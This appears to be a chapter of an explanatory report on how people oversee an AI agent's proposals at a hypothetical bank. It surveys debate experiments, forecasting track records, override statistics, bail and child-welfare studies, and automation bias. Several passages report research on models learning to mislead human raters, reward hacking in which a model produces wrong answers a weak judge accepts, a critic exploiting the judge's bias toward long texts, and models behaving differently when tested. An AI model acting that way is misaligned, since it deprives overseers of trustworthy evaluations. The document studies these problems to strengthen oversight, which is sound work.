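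Track records are the best of the five, in Goldman's view. A statement that only experts can judge now (an "esoteric" one) may become one that anyone can check later ("exoteric"). Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else understands how they do it. Track records suit AI systems particularly well because the bank can make its agent write down a prediction for every plan, while human experts seldom write down enough of them for anyone to check.

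*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that a layperson who faces conflicting experts will reliably reach a better justified judgement. Settling the question herself is also unpromising, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to make more use of the experts' disagreement to help the layperson judge.

### Two AI systems argue before a judge

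In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers test debate by comparing it with two alternatives, one in which the judge gets no help and one in which the judge hears a single adviser. In most of these experiments, they make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time.

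In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long, which the debaters could read but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and the debaters argued for three rounds. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after hearing a single adviser and 60 per cent with no help. Their confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy, as they were right 94 per cent of the time in the 65 per cent of debates that left them at least 75 per cent confident.

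Much of this depended on software that marked every quotation matching the story word for word. Without it, Khan and colleagues acknowledge, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a story in which that answer was right. Debates over the bank's plans would need similar protection, such as a link from every claim about the customer to the record it came from.

Debate helps a judge less when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as judges on nine sets of questions, including reading, mathematics, logic and science. When only the debaters could see the article a question was about, most judges did better with a debate than without help, but better still when they could read the article. When judges and debaters had the same information, judges did better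 with a debate than with a single adviser, but little or no better than when they answered alone. The weakest judge did worse with a debate, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. A reviewer who can open the customer's file should therefore read it before listening to arguments about it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already held an opinion. It recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

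Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or merely supported exploratory research. About half the human judges began with a false belief about the general subject. The judges could not consult a source, but the researchers did not hide from them anything that the debaters could see. The next table compares the results with those of Khan and colleagues. The "before" figures for Khan's experiment come from judges who had no help. For Carro's experiment, they come from the same judges as the later figures, before those judges had read anything.

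| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% → 76% | 48% → 54% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | Not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |
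| Carro and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72% → 48% | Not tested |

The gain for people in Carro's experiment is less impressive than it looks because they started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They could have achieved more than half of it by dropping their false beliefs and guessing at random. Their final score of 58 per cent is still a poor basis for approving a proposal. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised the score to 65 per cent. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

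The results for AI judges vary so much that a bank could not assume debate would help whichever model it used. The drop for Gemma is too large to be chance, though the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change the judge's mind.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic made the judge accept wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often it rejected right ones.

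In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and its presence led the judge to do less checking of its own. In one of these pairings, the judge reached 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts through its own reasoning when there was no critic. With a critic, that fell to 16 to 31 per cent, because the judge summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge.

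They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, and on the programming problems a second adviser who argued for the solution didn't close the gap either. So the bank could skip the full debate and attach one objection from a different system to each plan, with links to the evidence. The reviewer would then have to look up that evidence, which takes a minute if the objection is that a payment falls two days before the customer's wages arrive.

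All these experiments used questions with known answers, which were needed to calculate the judges' accuracy. Repayment plans are more open-ended. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also help with open-ended work, such as designing an experiment, but they call this a hypothesis.

### When approval rewards convincing mistakes

The debaters in most of these experiments had not trained against the judge, and such training can make the problem worse. In a common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to get higher ratings. If the raters cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, a persuasive wrong answer can get the same rating as a right one, so the model learns to persuade as well as learning the subject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that this kind of training can encourage answers that are convincing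 but factually flawed.

Experiments with single advisers fit this finding. When Khan and colleagues selected a single adviser's most persuasive arguments, the judge's accuracy fell, because the adviser became relatively more persuasive when it was wrong. The same selection raised accuracy when there were two debaters. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, some advisers chose which answer to defend. They chose correctly in 71 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question, but judges were about as likely to believe a wrong choice as a right one. Judges who also heard an opponent were much better at noticing a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one.

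In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them in training. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Anyone who saw only the judge's approval figures would have thought the model was still improving.

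Adding a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

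The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but also cut off some explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, it is probably normal for a critic to learn to fool the judge.

The bank could create the same problem without training a model, by trying several sets of instructions for its agent and keeping whichever gets the most approvals. If reviewers cannot tell good plans from bad ones, the bank is selecting for plans that look good. A rising approval rate is then no evidence that the plans are improving, so the bank should choose between sets of instructions by what later happens to customers.

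### Research reports that experts rejected

AI agents now also write up research, and a reader who hasn't done the work can seldom tell whether the conclusions hold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested such conclusions using questions that experts had already answered in two unpublished papers. The researchers gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The experts then graded what the agents wrote.

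The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results outright. A second model in a different software setup failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. But unlike an ordinary reviewer, these authors had spent months on the subject and knew what a good answer would contain.

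Reviewers who see only the finished paper may be more generous. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers by an AI agent as acceptable or borderline for a workshop, though not for a main conference. Nobody had compared these reviewers' standards with human decisions, so their ratings cannot yet stand in for an expert's. The more favorable ratings also do not prove that AI reviewers are lenient, because the papers were different.

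The bank can use the method of the first experiment. It could ask experienced debt advisers to spend several hours on each of thirty old cases, then give the agent the same files without the advisers' plans or any later records. The advisers would grade the agent's plans without knowing who wrote them. This would take far too long for daily use, but it would give the bank an informed opinion of the agent before any customer relies on its plans.

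### Building a track record

The bank may be unable to judge a plan's overall quality, but it can observe some of the plan's consequences. It can therefore require the agent to attach forecasts to every plan, such as "there is a 90 per cent chance that this customer will make her first six payments on time". Each forecast needs a probability, a date and a definition of success that two people would apply in the same way. The bank should store the forecast where neither the agent nor the reviewer can change it.

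Once the date has passed, the bank can score the forecast. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the customer pays and 0.81 if she doesn't. Suppose the agent has made forecasts for 200 plans:

| Forecast | Plans | Customers who paid on time | Average Brier score |
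|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 88 | 0.106 |
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 0.250 |
| All | 200 | 140 | 0.178 |

These forecasts are well *calibrated*, meaning that events happen about as often as the agent predicts. With 100 plans at 90 per cent, the number of successes would usually fall between 84 and 96 by chance alone, so 88 is no cause for concern. But a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing one customer from another. A clerk who wrote "70 per cent" on every file would be perfectly calibrated here, because 140 of the 200 customers paid. The clerk's Brier score would be 0.21, and the agent's is better at 0.178, so its forecasts do give some information about which plans will last.

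The bank should also ask reviewers for their own forecasts on a sample of plans, before they see the agent's. Otherwise it won't know whether the agent forecasts better than the people who oversee it.

If reviewers reject the worst plans, the forecasts for those plans can never be checked, and the agent looks better on its record than it is. The agent should therefore also forecast what would happen under the plan the reviewer prefers, so that one forecast can be checked whichever plan the bank adopts. An agent could also earn an excellent score by proposing plans so mild that every customer can keep to them. To prevent this, the bank needs forecasts of more than one outcome, such as how much debt remains after a year and whether the customer falls behind on rent.

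A forecaster with a perfect record might still recommend the wrong plan, because its forecasts can be checked only for the plan that the bank carried out. When a reviewer considers two plans equally acceptable, the bank can choose between them at random. After a few hundred such cases, it can compare the two groups and learn something about how the plans it didn't choose would have turned out. Like any trial run, this needs enough cases and enough time. A company can rarely do this with business strategies, because it usually has only one at a time and may wait years for the result.

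A track record also describes only one version of the agent. Goldman thinks it reasonable to extend some trust from proven experts to the people they trained. Extending trust from one version of a model to the next is riskier, because the new version may be better on average but worse at the one task the bank cares about. The bank could run the new version on old cases, with the later records removed, but it should give more weight to forecasts about real customers. Models that detect that they are being tested may behave differently, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

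A forecast cannot determine what the customer would have wanted, because some people would rather pay for longer and keep the car, while others would give up the car to be free of the debt a year sooner. The bank can ask her which she prefers before it sets the plan, and can ask again six months later whether she would still choose it.

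## When to overrule an AI system's proposal

A reviewer who thinks a proposal is wrong may be mistaken. At the hypothetical bank, she usually is, because so few of the agent's proposals are wrong.

### How much one objection is worth

Suppose reviewers correctly judge 90 per cent of right proposals and 90 per cent of wrong ones. If 20 of a day's 2,000 proposals are wrong, the reviewers would object to 18 of those and to 198 of the 1,980 right ones. Only 18 of their 216 objections, or about 8 per cent, would be justified.

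Now suppose an equally good colleague looks at those 216 proposals without knowing what the first reviewer thought, and a third colleague looks at whatever the second one also objects to. On average, this is what remains:

| Independent objections | Wrong proposals | Right proposals | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 198 | 8% |
| Two | 16.2 | 19.8 | 45% |
| Three | 14.6 | 2.0 | 88% |

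Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before anyone checks a proposal, the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 99. Each objection multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds are 9 to 99 after one objection, 81 to 99 after two, and 729 to 99 after three.

The starting odds matter as much as the reviewer's skill. If the agent got 10 per cent of its proposals wrong, the odds that a proposal is wrong would start at 1 to 9, and one objection would bring them to even, or 50 per cent. An objection to a type of proposal that the agent often gets wrong therefore deserves more weight than one to a type it rarely gets wrong, so the bank needs a separate error rate for each type.

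Reviewers can also make their objections more informative by raising fewer false alarms. A reviewer with the same catch rate but a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would be right in 48 per cent of her objections, slightly more often than two of the original reviewers are when they both object.

These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If the same cases mislead them both, such as a refund for a customer who has just moved abroad, the second objection is weaker evidence that the proposal is wrong. Suppose that, among the proposals the first reviewer stopped, the second objects to 95 per cent of the wrong ones and half of the right ones. Two objections would then be justified 15 per cent of the time instead of 45. Requiring several reviewers to object before a proposal is blocked also lets more errors through. If the bank blocked only proposals that drew three objections,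 it would miss more than five of the twenty wrong ones.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Whether 8 per cent is enough to block a proposal depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the proposal is wrong, *H* the harm of carrying out a wrong action and *C* the cost of blocking a right one. Going ahead has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as saying that

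*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

In the case of the disputed 180-euro card payment, the bank loses 180 euros if it refunds a payment that the customer did make. If it refuses an honest customer, she loses 180 euros and the complaint costs, say, another 60 to handle, so *C* is 240. The bank should then refuse only if the chance that the refund is wrong is above 240/420, or 57 per cent. Even two independent objections don't raise the chance to that level.

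But the bank can also investigate. Suppose an hour of a reviewer's time costs 40 euros and always settles who made the payment. The expected costs, in euros, are then:

| Objections so far | Chance the refund is wrong | Pay | Refuse | Investigate for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.80 | 237.60 | 40 |
| One | 8% | 15 | 220 | 40 |
| Two | 45% | 81 | 132 | 40 |
| Three | 88% | 158 | 29 | 40 |

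After one objection, paying is cheaper than an hour's investigation, but a quick second opinion is better than either. It takes another reviewer ninety seconds and costs one euro. Five times in six she won't object, which brings the chance of an error back to 1 per cent, and the bank can pay. If she objects too, the bank investigates. The expected cost of this plan is about 9 euros, compared with 15 for paying at once and 220 for refusing.

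An objection should therefore often lead to another check instead of a rejection. A check is worthwhile when it costs less than either of the mistakes it might prevent, after allowing for how likely each mistake is. Before anyone objects, a proposed refund is so likely to be right that an hour of checking would gain little. After one or two objections, there is enough doubt that paying and refusing are both risky, and the hour is justified.

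The result is very different for the 6,000-euro transfer. If holding a correct transfer for a day costs 20 euros and sending a wrong one loses the full amount, the threshold is 20/6,020, or about 0.3 per cent. At an error rate of 1 per cent, every such transfer is above the threshold even before anyone objects, so the bank should hold them all for the two-minute check.

For some decisions, rejecting an AI system's proposal means choosing an alternative. A reviewer who rejects a repayment plan has to choose another one, and a judge who rejects a recommendation to release someone detains them instead. In these cases, an override helps only if the person's choice is better than the system's.

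### Bail judges against an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied when bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Before each hearing, the judges received the algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They could override it for any reason, but the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

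Comparing misconduct rates directly would be unfair, because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct among those released. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would get the same result, however strict the judge was. Any gap between the two reflects how well the judge predicts who will misbehave.

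To make this comparison, the researchers had to estimate some missing outcomes. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody could observe what they would have done if free. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, though they released different shares of them. For each cut-off on the risk scale, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below the cut-off had gone free.

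In the working paper, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The main result, which is the same in the published version, is that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The working paper estimates that 69 per cent did worse than chance, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

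The gap was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so the explanation does not seem to be that some judges cared more about serious offences. Even a simple algorithm that added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions produced this gap. A more sophisticated one would have beaten about 95 per cent of the judges.

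The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and used the information it also had in much the same way. Experience and a law degree made no clear difference, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Judges' results in the first half of the period helped predict their results in the second, which suggests that the differences were not due to luck alone.

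The better judges seem to have made better use of *private information*, which the judge had and the algorithm lacked. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when deciding whether to require money bail, while the others gave more weight to race. The better judges were also more likely to order supervision before trial or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and less likely to require money bail.

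The weaker judges had private information too, but it seems to have made their decisions worse. They were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because the researchers could not reliably score individual judges and had to sort them into two groups by their likely performance.

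A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests. A judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a random half of the cases. The judge went against the tool in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Always following the tool would have meant imposing cash bail on more people who would not have been arrested again if released without bail.

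The researchers also weighed the two kinds of mistake, much as the bank did with *C* and *H*. They found the judge preferable to the tool if one unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

These results are interim and do not necessarily contradict the first study, because the Wisconsin comparison did not hold strictness constant. The tool recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A tool can rank defendants well and still do badly because its threshold is too harsh. An organisation with that problem can relax the threshold, which is simpler than asking people to correct the tool one case at a time.

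### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a tool that sometimes showed the wrong score because of a technical fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the tool, which scored each case from 1 to 20 and flagged the highest-risk cases for "mandatory" investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case.

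The fault made the tool read some records as zero, so it could miss, for example, a family's earlier contact with child services. The county later found and fixed the problem. The researchers then worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

Workers went against the tool more often when its score was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher than the one shown, and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations mostly supported these choices. Of the families investigated, more than half of those with underestimated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

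The workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases the tool flagged as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake. In a follow-up paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) confirmed that workers corrected many of the faulty scores, but found slight automation bias in cases where dropping an investigation required a supervisor's approval. The paper also cites a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but sentenced more leniently when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low.

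De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the hotline workers' success. The workers could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. It is still unclear whether people who had always worked with the tool would do as well.

Workers who formed their own views from the records and gave the score only some weight would have departed from it most often when it was wrong, even if they suspected no fault. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found similarly selective use of scores in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores, which give little information about whether a family is at unusually high or low risk.

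The child-welfare and bail studies tested different skills. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged hotline workers' decisions against the corrected score, so their study shows that people can notice when a tool has the facts wrong. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could predict better than a tool that was working properly, and most could not. The hotline workers could also look up the records behind the score, while the judges generally decided from a short report before hearing from the defendant or either lawyer. The bank's reviewers are therefore more likely to improve on the agent by checking its facts than by making their own forecasts from the same file.

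### Combining people and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as *Hedges' g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

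People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that knew which was better would therefore, on average, have got better results by using that one alone.

The average hides an important difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three accuracy figures from each of two tasks in one earlier study:

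| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Both tasks used the same procedure and an AI with the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. Overriding it lowered their accuracy by four points, though they still did much better with the AI than without it.

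In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Combining people and AI led to losses when people chose from a fixed set of options. It seemed to help when they created something such as a text or an image, although there were too few creative tasks to be sure of a gain.

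These experiments predate today's models, which are better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, more decisions now resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. But many participants were students or crowdworkers doing an unfamiliar task, and they could rarely gather further evidence, as a bank reviewer might by calling the customer.

Experts can also have difficulty using an AI system's advice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes an experiment in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well, on average, with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight. They also forgot that they and the tool were often looking at the same evidence, so they counted it twice. A reviewer at the bank would also count evidence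 twice if she made the repayment plan gentler because a customer's income was low, when the agent had already allowed for that.

### Learning from outcomes

Most participants in these experiments never found out whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten that included *outcome feedback*, meaning that participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Participants would have found it hard to discover where the AI tended to fail.

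The researchers compared the results with and without feedback. A positive *g* means that people and AI together outperformed whichever was better alone.

| Conditions | Hedges' *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results, no feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All results, with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI gave explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI gave explanations, with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

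A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the statistical model. Both intervals for the feedback groups include zero, so the studies do not show that feedback makes a team better than its best member. The evidence that feedback helps at all is strongest when the AI also gives explanations, where the estimated improvement is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. But this comparison includes only 24 results with feedback, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for several of these differences.

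An AI system's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to see how decisions turn out to learn which explanations to trust. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who later missed court or were arrested.

In ordinary work, people get this feedback on only some of their decisions. Judges never learn what the people they detained would have done if released, and reviewers seldom hear about refunds they wrongly approved. Reviewers who learn only from the outcomes they hear about could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

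### What justifies an override

The reason for an objection matters more than how strongly the reviewer feels about it. Suppose she finds that a repayment plan relies on a salary the customer no longer earns. If that is true of 40 per cent of wrong plans but only 0.1 per cent of right ones, finding it multiplies the odds that the plan is wrong by 400. The chance that it is wrong then rises from 1 per cent to 80 per cent, almost as much as after three of the general objections in the first table.

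The lost salary is an example of *information the AI lacked*. To recognise such information, the reviewer needs to know which records the agent used. If they included the customer's rent, the agent has probably allowed for it, and the reviewer should object only if the agent got the figure wrong. If the customer mentioned an upcoming operation on the telephone, the agent may not have that information. The missing information can also concern what the organisation wants. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on shop managers who improved on an automatic ordering system by considering how much work it took to handle the goods, which the system did not take into account.

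New information must also be relevant to the outcome. The weaker bail judges knew many things that the algorithm did not, such as whether a defendant had a telephone number. The bank can guard against overrides based on irrelevant information by having reviewers record the reason for each override and later checking which reasons led to better results. Writing down a reason may also make reviewers less afraid of being blamed for an override. That fear could help explain why Albright's judges followed lenient recommendations.

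*A broken rule* justifies overruling a proposal without predicting its outcome, but the reviewer should be able to name the rule. If the agent proposes a 250-euro refund and its limit is 200, the reviewer should stop the payment even if the customer is almost certainly honest. Whoever set the limit has already weighed the risk of refunding dishonest customers against the risk of refusing honest ones, and only someone with the authority to make exceptions should allow one.

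A reviewer who thinks something is wrong with a proposal, but can't point to new information or a broken rule, should ask for a second opinion or look for evidence. Her unease could be an early sign of a real problem or a reaction to a bad case she saw that morning.

*A changed situation* can make the agent's past record a poor guide. Suppose a factory closes and the agent keeps basing the former workers' repayment plans on their old wages. The bank's usual error rate of 1 per cent no longer applies to those customers. If their rate is now 10 per cent, even a general objection is as likely to be right as wrong, and if most of the plans assume wages that have stopped, the rate could be far higher. The first reviewer to notice should be able to have all the former workers' plans paused until the agent has their new incomes, because her colleagues may be approving others.

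## Designing the review and testing it with planted errors

A reviewer can overrule only the mistakes she notices. At the invented bank, reviewers missed five of the day's twenty wrong proposals, though they may well have been doing their best. Some of those misses depend on how the bank presents proposals and organises the reviewers' day, and the bank can change both. The bank has to measure the catch rate to find out whether a change helps.

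### Why careful people miss errors

Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a twenty-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent did. Half the doctors were given the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

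Doctors given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors whose suggestions were flawed in three cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points on each of them. But the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from flawed ones.

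Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Ten correct ratings were enough to make the radiologists rely on the system this much, and the bank's reviewers see about 99 right proposals for every wrong one.

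People also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested an AI diagnosis tool and several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Fluent written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study by the lead author's university department, Columbia DBMI. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but they too deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own, especially when a written explanation came with it.

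Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of them. They missed 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything give up the search sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that false alarms also fell when targets were rare. People were demanding more evidence before reporting a target, but could still recognise one almost as well.

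The bank's error rate of 1 per cent matches the hardest of these conditions, but reading a refund file is so unlike searching a picture that the 30 per cent miss rate may not apply. Even if it did, a better agent would still be worth having, because reviewers would miss 6 of 20 wrong proposals a day at that rate, compared with 32 of 200 at a 16 per cent miss rate.

### Losing practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and follows the work, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. The Air France pilots were in this position when their autopilot disconnected and they had to fly by hand.

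The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

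The comparison of the two periods was not randomised. Zhou points out that the patients differed, that statistical adjustment may not have removed all the effects of those differences, and that the study does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. A small change in that time could explain much of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

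| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may wear off. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a real decline, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one.

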